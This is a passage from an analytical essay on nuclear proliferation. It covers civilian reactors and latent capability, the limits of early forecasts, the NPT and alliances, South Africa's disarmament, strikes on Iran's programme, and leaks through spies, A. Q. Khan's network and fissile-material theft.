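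In Sweden this dependence developed by accident. The government had hoped to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, but its reactors relied on American heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen). By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that light water reactors made more financial sense. These needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with American inspections, and Sweden never began a full weapons programme.

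The threat of sanctions worked less well elsewhere. France built its bomb before the United States had a firm policy against new nuclear states. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important, and later reopened civilian nuclear trade with India. WISE International argues that Japan and South Korea could now expect any punishment to be short.

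American suppliers have also lost much of their market. They had won contracts for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Russia has long supplied fuel and taken it back after use, which gives its customers less reason to enrich or reprocess. It is less certain that Russia would cut off a customer that was building a bomb. Miller found a near-zero effect in a period when the United States controlled much of the trade and often used that control, so the finding gives no reason to think that reactors would be equally harmless if suppliers stopped caring what their customers did.

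### CIRUS and the Indian test

India's CIRUS research reactor, near Mumbai, is the clearest evidence that civilian nuclear technology and weapons are linked. Canada supplied the reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water, under agreements from 1956 in which India promised to use them peacefully. The IAEA did not yet exist, and India never accepted international inspection of the reactor.

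Several features of CIRUS suited it to making plutonium for bombs. Its heavy water allowed it to run on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant or a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. Natural uranium is also almost entirely uranium-238, the raw material for plutonium. Its operators could remove the fuel after a fairly short time, before much of the plutonium-239 had turned into heavier isotopes that complicate bomb design.

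India built a reprocessing plant on the same site in the 1960s, ostensibly to supply plutonium for fast breeder reactors, power reactors that can make more plutonium than they consume. In May 1974, India carried out a nuclear test with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

Civilian cooperation thus gave India a source of bomb material, and plans for nuclear power gave it a reason to separate that material. India might eventually have obtained the material without the Canadian reactor, CIRUS, since it later built a larger plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, mainly on its own. But Dhruva started only in 1985, so CIRUS probably saved India years.

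India's 1974 nuclear test did not depend on a power station. The country's first, at Tarapur, opened in 1969 with American enriched fuel under international inspection. The test did not depend on medical isotopes either. The CIRUS reactor made isotopes and plutonium from the same supply of neutrons, but using the isotopes in hospitals did not help separate the plutonium.

WISE International is right that Miller's statistics miss this link, because he excludes research reactors. He does so because many countries with research reactors, including Denmark, Ghana and Jamaica, had never developed even nuclear power. Research reactors also differ enormously in size. CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, while Ghana's reactor has about 30 kilowatts and produces hardly any plutonium. Counting all research reactors together would therefore hide the danger of the few large ones.

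### Japan, Germany and latent capability

West Germany began building its first power reactor in 1958 and Japan in 1960. Both built large nuclear industries, and neither has acquired nuclear weapons.

This does not prove that reactors have no influence on such decisions, because Japan and West Germany had other reasons for restraint. The United States had promised to protect both countries, and it pressed West Germany hard to stay non-nuclear. The Japanese public also strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Miller thinks Japan's nuclear industry further discouraged a weapons programme, because one would have threatened the industry's uranium imports. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons, because they feared harming their plans to reprocess used fuel.

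WISE International cites the same reprocessing programme as evidence on the other side, because it gives Japan separated plutonium and therefore a latent weapons capability. A state has this capability if it has no nuclear weapons but could build them fairly quickly. Researchers usually treat an enrichment or reprocessing plant as the sign of it. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 but still has a commercial enrichment plant at Gronau, so giving up nuclear power did not remove the facility most relevant to a bomb.

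Latent capability has spread much further than weapons have. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach count 31 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing facilities at some point between 1939 and 2012. Miller counts 21 countries that had such facilities but never acquired nuclear weapons, and 15 of those had nuclear energy programmes. Separated civilian plutonium has also accumulated. WISE International estimates the world's stock at about 290 tonnes at the start of 2017, which it reckons would be enough for 29,000 weapons.

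As Miller points out, a state with only a latent capability cannot start a nuclear war, so it adds nothing to the present danger from existing arsenals. But it could build weapons faster in a crisis, and its rivals may react to that possibility long before it decides whether to build them. Some research suggests that latent capability gives a state bargaining power or deters threats. Michael Shellenberger, a campaigner for nuclear power, believes that power plants deter enemies in this way and that American exporters should use this as a selling point. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link* criticizes his argument. The argument is also technically weak, since a country that only runs reactors on imported fuel cannot use them to build an arsenal quickly.

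### Which technologies have helped states get the bomb

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the civilian facilities most clearly linked to weapons programmes. South Africa used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant that later made uranium for its weapons. India and Pakistan used theirs to justify plants that let them produce fissile material, though Pakistan also relied on enrichment designs that A. Q. Khan stole from Europe's civilian industry. Brown and Kaplow's finding fits this pattern because it concerns aid for the fuel cycle, not the IAEA's work on medicine or farming.

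Some reactors are also implicated. CIRUS is the main example among research reactors, and France built gas-cooled, graphite-moderated power reactors that produced both electricity and plutonium for its bombs. The case against an ordinary light water power station is much weaker, at least where the owner imports the fuel and has no reprocessing plant. The danger rises sharply if the owner later acquires the means to extract plutonium from the used fuel. Imported medical isotopes are even less of a concern, since a hospital's technetium generator, for example, contains no uranium or plutonium for a bomb.

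This has led to a dispute about the terms on which countries should sell reactors. In 2009 the United States agreed to supply civilian technology to the United Arab Emirates on condition that it gave up making nuclear fuel, and the Obama administration later negotiated the same condition with Taiwan, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. Supporters call this condition the "gold standard". Miller thinks the United States should not insist on it, because buyers can turn to Russia, and every lost sale reduces American influence. WISE International replies that the main reason to want that influence is to stop other countries from enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

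The historical cases support imposing the condition wherever a buyer will accept it, because the plants it rules out have mattered most. If the buyer would instead go to a supplier that asks for less, Miller's objection is stronger, and a sale with inspections and American fuel may be better.

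## Why are there only nine nuclear-armed states?

Nine is far fewer nuclear-armed states than most forecasters expected in the early 1960s. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970. He thought a president in the 1970s might have to face 15, 20 or 25. He was arguing for a nuclear test ban and meant the numbers as a warning of what would happen if the talks failed.

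The forecast came from a secret study that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a month earlier. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, describes the study in Asterisk magazine. McNamara named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell by 50–80%.

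| State | First test or first weapon | Number of holders afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 4 |
| China | 1964 | 5 |
| Israel | About 1967, with no acknowledged test | 6 |
| India | 1974 (one test; usable weapons came later) | 7 |
| South Africa | About 1979; dismantled by 1991 | 8 |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s; first test in 1998 | 9 |
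| North Korea | 2006 | 9 |

The table leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which briefly had Soviet warheads on their territory. Six states had nuclear weapons in 1970, not ten. India became the seventh with its test in 1974, and the total has risen by only two since then.

McNamara was right about four of his eight countries, though only China and Israel built weapons by his deadline. He did not name Pakistan or North Korea, which were much poorer than most of the countries he did name. Forecasters at the time tended to assume that any country able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country with the physical ability had yet resisted the temptation.

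### The material and the design

One reason so few states have nuclear weapons is that fissile material is hard to produce. A bomb needs several kilograms of it, and producing it is most of the work of building one. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project. More than 80 per cent of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, while about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

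Designing a weapon turned out to be a much smaller obstacle. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. Livermore called this the Nth Country Experiment, because officials were worried about which country would be the next, or "nth", to get the bomb. The two could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, in case an expert's raised eyebrows gave something away (National Security Archive, 2025).

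Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists chose to design a plutonium bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki. They could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but they found plutonium more interesting and thought the design had more room for improvement. Two critics pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

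Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, later told them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

The three physicists had help that a poor country might lack, including Livermore's computers. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done the same; these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that even stolen blueprints would convey the understanding and practical skill needed to make a bomb. Nobody built the device, so the experiment provides good evidence about design but little about manufacture.

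It did include a rough estimate of what the material would cost. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, enough for five to ten weapons, the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor, five times the size of India's CIRUS, and plants to process uranium and plutonium. Building all this would cost $60 million, perhaps $600 million in today's money, and running it with several hundred staff would cost about $10 million a year. That would be hard for any terrorist group but within reach of many governments. North Korea and Pakistan eventually managed it, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to.

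The difficulty of making fissile material therefore does not explain why Sweden, Japan and West Germany never built a bomb. But that difficulty does mean a weapons programme usually takes years and needs large buildings, foreign equipment and many staff, so other governments often have time to notice it and try to stop it.

### "Easy nukes"

That time depends on a fact of nature that nobody knew when the research began. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had been easy to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's version, Szilard realises that anyone can set one off by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

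Szilard wants to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret further. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Physicists who have lost their jobs will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it independently. Once a few cities have been destroyed, governments may try to confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with constant surveillance and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic outcome. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

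If ten million people could make a bomb, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using one in a given year, the world should expect ten nuclear explosions a year. Treaties and threats of retaliation work on governments, which are few and have something to lose, but they would not stop every aggrieved person who could make a bomb from common materials such as a battery.

Bostrom concludes that people were lucky that bombs are hard to make. His example, in which metal and electricity can cause a nuclear explosion, may be impossible, because lightning would have been setting off such explosions for billions of years. But a milder version is quite realistic. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so its share of natural uranium has been falling since the Earth formed. Two billion years ago it was nearly 4 per cent, the level of today's reactor fuel. Enriching natural uranium to that level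 now takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Enrichment is this hard partly because humans appeared after so much of the uranium-235 had decayed.

The thought experiment shows that politics was never the only reason so few states have the bomb, though it gives no estimate of how likely an easy route to mass destruction was, or is.

### The treaty and the alliances

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more nuclear powers in the 1960s, though they agreed on little else. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968.

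The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. The five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology and can expect help with it.

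The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and the Asterisk essay compares it to a white picket fence. France and China did not join until 1992, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out at first. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed other governments. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had expected one new nuclear power in the decade to 1976, but soon after the test it listed ten candidates. Exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. The treaty's membership grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975, and is now 191.

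Inspection also improved slowly, usually after a failure. Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors check the material and sites that a government declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites until the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, but only in the 140 or so states that have accepted it.

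No state has tested a nuclear weapon while bound by the NPT not to acquire one. This record overstates the treaty's effect, because the governments most determined to have the bomb mostly stayed out of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. But Iraq, Libya and Syria sought weapons as members, and all three failed. Even if the treaty did not change their minds, it made inspections and sanctions against them easier to justify.

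Alliances probably did more to restrain the richer countries. A state under American protection had less need for its own bomb, and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection if that state started to build one. Moscow suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies.

McNamara's list offers a rough test, because he drew it up before anyone knew the outcome. Japan, West Germany and Australia had American protection, and none of them built a bomb. China, India, Israel and South Africa could not count on any ally to use nuclear weapons in their defence, and all four built one. Sweden fits less well, since it was officially neutral and still gave up the idea. Britain and France are clearer exceptions, because both built bombs despite being American allies. A guarantee helps only if the ally believes it, and President de Gaulle of France openly doubted that the United States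 would risk its own cities for European ones.

The Asterisk essay suggests that a norm against acquiring the weapons may matter even more than guarantees, export controls or sanctions. For example, all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which lets neighbours reassure each other and avoid an arms race. That may be right, but the effect of a norm is hard to separate from the effect of a lack of motive. Most countries have no enemy against whom a bomb would be much use, and they would probably not have built one even without a treaty.

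### South Africa gives up its weapons

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It enriched its own uranium at a plant near Pretoria, and it had six bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989.

South Africa's white-minority government worried about Soviet-backed forces in Angola, where Cuba had tens of thousands of troops. The government was under a United Nations arms embargo and had no reliable allies. Its officials later said they would have revealed their nuclear bombs in an emergency, hoping to force the United States to step in, but had never planned to use them in battle.

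By the time de Klerk took office, the danger was fading. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed in December 1988, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk decided in 1989 to scrap the weapons, and engineers took them apart over the next two years. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. IAEA inspectors then used the enrichment plant's operating records to check that no uranium was missing.

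Some observers suspect that de Klerk also did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by Nelson Mandela's African National Congress. Sanctions over apartheid seem to have mattered less. South Africa showed that a state can disarm completely and let outsiders confirm it, but it had a tiny arsenal, a fading threat and a government about to lose power, and none of today's nine nuclear-armed states is in that position.

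### Bombing Iran's programme

Force is the most direct way to keep a state from getting the bomb, but past attempts have had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret work on enrichment. Syria does not seem to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

Iran has been an NPT member since 1970 and denies wanting nuclear weapons. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that could be enough for ten bombs if enriched a little further.

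Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a war whose first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting died down in April, but there is still no nuclear agreement.

The bombing has clearly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But nobody outside Iran can say what happened to the uranium it had already enriched. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have had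 no access to other facilities. By November the agency could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know exactly where it is. An American institute has also spotted a fortified site being built quickly inside a mountain about 60 kilometres away. The institute says the site's purpose is unclear, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*.

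Neither side has moved much since. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says inspectors cannot return to the damaged sites until the war is permanently over. In early October its government was considering a Russian offer to take its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. In November Iran's security chief repeated that the country would not send its uranium abroad under any deal with Washington (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

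Iran could also leave the NPT by giving three months' notice. Members of parliament have already drafted bills for withdrawal and are waiting for the leadership to decide, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

Air strikes work best against large, fixed plants, but Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium is small enough to move by truck. The attacks have probably made it much harder for Iran to enrich more, but they have also ended the inspections that would have given warning if it tried to make bombs from the uranium it already has. Other governments may also notice that Iran was attacked when it had no bomb, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it built one.

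### Strain on the treaty and the alliances

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document after four weeks of talks, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Geo News (2026) describes how negotiators kept weakening the text to try to reach consensus. They removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all mention of North Korea's programme and a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START.

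The treaty still binds its members despite the failed conference. The reviews of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and no wave of new nuclear powers followed, so the latest failure is weak evidence that one is coming. However, it suggests that members can no longer agree on even a mild statement about the hardest cases.

Doubts among America's allies may be more serious, because alliances restrained the countries best able to build a bomb. In January 2023 Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, said his country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States promised South Korea a larger part in planning for nuclear war, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT. Polls still regularly find that around 70 per cent of South Koreans want their own bomb. In March 2025 Donald Tusk, the Polish prime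 minister, told parliament Poland should explore options related to nuclear weapons.

Neither Poland nor South Korea could build nuclear weapons quickly. Poland has no power reactor. South Korea has a large nuclear industry but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and an agreement with the United States restricts both activities. South Korea would have to build such a plant first, which would give the United States time to respond with threats or a more convincing security guarantee.

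## How has nuclear capability leaked from the states that hold it?

A country without an enrichment or reprocessing plant needs years to build a bomb, unless it can get some of what it lacks from elsewhere. With only a bomb design, it still has to do nearly all the expensive work. Centrifuges or a reprocessing plant shorten the slowest step, making fissile material. Stolen fissile material removes that step, and with a finished weapon the country only has to get past the locks. Since 1941, designs, production technology, fissile material and whole arsenals have all ended up outside the control of the states that made them.

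### Spies at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence first heard about British and American interest in an atomic bomb in September 1941, probably from John Cairncross, a British official. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, also inferred the project from its secrecy. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes how papers on fission suddenly became scarce in Britain and the United States. Flerov noticed and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

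Soviet leaders were slow to act on leaked nuclear research. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that a British report on how to build an atomic bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army advanced on the city. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the material was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

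The most valuable Soviet spy at Los Alamos was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team. He explained implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with conventional explosives until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Theodore Hall, another physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed on information about implosion. None of the three knew that the others were spying, so Moscow could check Fuchs's account against Hall's. *Oscar Seborer*, a paper from the laboratory, is about a fourth spy, whom historians did not identify publicly until 2019. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb of virtually the same design as the first American one.

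OSTI estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme 12 to 18 months or more. The Federation of American Scientists mentions other estimates of about two years, and Holloway has said only that it saved months or even years. Nobody can be much more precise, because the comparison is with a Soviet programme without espionage, which never took place. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. By 1941 two of them had calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about ten kilograms of uranium, drawing partly on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain.

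The stolen design did not help with the worst shortage, uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Its scientists had found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, estimated this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it.

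The Soviet test in August 1949 badly surprised American officials. An intelligence report that year had given mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest, according to Asterisk. If spies saved the Soviet Union two years, it would still have had a bomb in 1951 without them, earlier than the report's most likely date. The forecasters' larger mistake was to underestimate Soviet physics and industry. The Nth Country Experiment later confirmed that a few capable physicists could work out a design by themselves.

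### From URENCO to Pakistan

A. Q. Khan took a method of making fissile material, which was more useful to a poor country. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for URENCO, the company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. In late 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at URENCO's plant in Almelo, translating German documents about its most advanced centrifuges into Dutch.

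After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, A. Q. Khan wrote to Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, to offer his help. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. The names were probably as valuable as the designs, because Pakistan could not yet make most of the components. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at enormous speed, and small flaws in the rotor or bearings can wreck it. Pakistan's agents bought the components one type at a time in Europe, where export rules often covered complete centrifuges but not their parts.

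In 1976 Khan took charge of an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad. His first centrifuge, the P-1, followed a Dutch design and had an aluminium rotor. The P-2 followed a German design, and its steel rotor let it spin faster and enrich more. By the mid-1980s Kahuta could produce uranium for bombs.

The Dutch authorities had suspected Khan before he left. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister when Khan left, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let him go so that it could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court threw out the verdict because the summons had not been properly served on him.

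### Khan's customers

Khan's suppliers could equip other countries as well as Pakistan, and when Pakistan moved to the P-2 centrifuge, he had used P-1s to sell. The business ran largely through Dubai, with help from engineers and traders in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa, Turkey and Malaysia.

Iran was the first known customer. Its officials met Khan's middlemen in Dubai in 1987 and bought drawings and sample parts for the P-1 centrifuge. In the mid-1990s they bought more drawings and enough parts for 500 machines. Iran's first production model, the IR-1, is essentially a P-1, so the enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer locate comes from a programme that began with these purchases.

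North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of the scandal. Many analysts think North Korea supplied missile technology to Pakistan. In 2010 North Korean officials showed American visitors a plant that they said had 2,000 centrifuges.

Libya tried to buy everything it needed to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. From 1997 it obtained 20 complete P-1 centrifuges, parts for about 200 more and some uranium hexafluoride, and it ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts, and its managers later said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The network also gave Libya drawings of a Chinese nuclear weapon design, which China had probably given to Pakistan in the early 1980s.

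The network collapsed in 2003. An Iranian opposition group had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. Iran said the traces had arrived on imported parts, and most of them did turn out to match uranium from Pakistan. American and British intelligence had been following Khan's suppliers for several years and had an informant among them. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain. In December it announced that it would give up its weapons programme, and the documents and equipment it handed over implicated Khan.

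Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. David Albright, a physicist who has studied the network, doubts both that Khan acted entirely alone and that he always followed orders. At a meeting reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), Albright said Khan had some high-level support for the centrifuge transfers to North Korea, but not for those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

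Closing the network did not undo the leak. Investigators found designs for a smaller, more advanced warhead on computers belonging to its Swiss members, and nobody knows how many other copies exist.

However, none of Khan's three customers got its first bomb from him. Libya never built a working enrichment plant, and many of its parts were still in crates in 2003. Iran has no bomb. North Korea's first test used plutonium, which it had produced without a smuggler's help. WISE International points out that the reactor that made the plutonium followed a British power reactor design, and the reprocessing plant followed the design of Eurochemic, a Belgian plant that served the nuclear power industry.

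### Help between governments

Some governments have deliberately given other states the kind of help that Khan sold. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" for state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade fissile material or fuel-cycle facilities, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that states that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

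France gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance from 1959 to 1965, including a reactor at Dimona and an underground plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967. The Soviet Union helped China start an enrichment plant at Lanzhou before withdrawing its engineers in 1960. China finished the plant and used uranium from it in its first nuclear test in 1964.

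In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig argues that strategy matters more than money when governments help other states get nuclear weapons. The spread of these weapons harms powerful states most, because it limits where they can use their armies. A supplier is therefore more likely to help when the new arsenal would constrain its enemy, and less likely when it would constrain the supplier itself. France's help to Israel fits this, since France saw Israel as a counterweight to Egypt, which was supporting the rebels in French Algeria. China's help to Pakistan fits even better, since both regarded India as a rival.

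Kroenig's result, like Fuhrmann's on civilian agreements, may partly reflect ambitions that the recipients already had. This concern is weaker for Kroenig's cases than for Fuhrmann's research reactors and training courses, because the help went directly to the hardest part of building a weapon. At the Carnegie Endowment meeting, Kroenig said that help with a light water reactor, for example, poses less of a threat. Some cases are also hard to classify. If Albright is right about Libya, that transfer was not state-sponsored and falls outside Kroenig's definition.

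### Stolen uranium and plutonium

Most of the material that could be stolen to make bombs is in the nine nuclear-armed states. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates total stocks at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, not counting material that has been in a reactor, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium.

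The main record of thefts and losses is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. It covers all radioactive material, including contaminated scrap metal. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, which Nuclear Engineering International breaks down by whether they involved trafficking or malicious use. The IAEA (2019) counted the cases involving weapon-usable material through 2018. The table combines both sets of figures.

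| Was there trafficking or malicious use? | All incidents, 1993–2025 | With highly enriched uranium, 1993–2018 | With plutonium, 1993–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, or probably | 359 | 12 | 2 |
| Unclear | 1,120 | 3 | 1 |
| No, or probably not | 3,147 | 18 | 1 |

The plutonium column excludes smoke detectors and neutron sources, which contain plutonium but are of little use to a bomb-maker. With these excluded, only 14 of the 285 trafficking cases known by 2018 involved weapon-usable material. Some of the 18 cases in the bottom row were contaminated metal found in scrapyards.

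The quantities were also small. NTI's *Illicit Trafficking* lists nearly 20 known cases of unauthorised possession, totalling almost 20 kilograms, roughly one part in 90,000 of today's world stock. No single seizure was enough for a bomb. The last seizure of kilogram quantities was in 1994, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). That December, police in Prague found 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 88 per cent.

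One of the earliest cases shows how easy such a theft could be. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch research institute near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of 90-per-cent enriched uranium, a little at a time over several months. The institute's accounts allowed for a small percentage of material to be lost during processing, and Smirnov kept his thefts within that margin, so nobody at Luch noticed. Police caught him by chance at a railway station with neighbours who had stolen batteries.

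Seizures of nuclear material reveal only the thefts that failed. In several cases there was credible evidence that the seized material was a sample from a larger stock. Stanev and Fetter used the reported seizures to estimate how much might be missing in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*. The estimate depends heavily on the share of thefts that police detect, which nobody knows. The missing amount is trivial if they catch half, but it could be enough for dozens of bombs if they catch one in a hundred.

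The long decline in seizures is mildly reassuring. Zaitseva and Steinhausler (2004) had already counted 17 cases of weapon-usable material that governments had confirmed to the IAEA, plus eight other credible cases. Most known cases therefore date from the years after the Soviet collapse, when guards and scientists were going unpaid. Of the 147 incidents of every type that states reported for 2024, the IAEA (2025) judged three likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 in 2025, mainly because states reported older incidents late.

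Civilian users lose radioactive material far more often, but most of it could not produce a nuclear explosion. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that most stolen or missing items are sources from industry, laboratories and hospitals, which thieves may want for their scrap value. Someone could pack such a source around ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb" and contaminate several streets.

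### The warheads left in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 3,400 of its strategic warheads were outside Russia. Ukraine had around 1,900, more than Britain, France and China had between them. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus about 80. Thousands of shorter-range weapons were also outside Russia, which had brought them back by May 1992.

The three new states had the weapons on their soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine could perhaps have bypassed the controls eventually, since it had missile factories and many engineers. Maintaining the arsenal would have been harder, because Ukraine had no plant for servicing warheads or making fissile material, and its economy was collapsing.

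Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in May 1992 to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Ukraine then bargained for better terms. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to send its warheads to Russia. In return it would receive American money, and fuel for its power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but not to defend them. Russia broke that promise in 2014 when it seized Crimea. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November.

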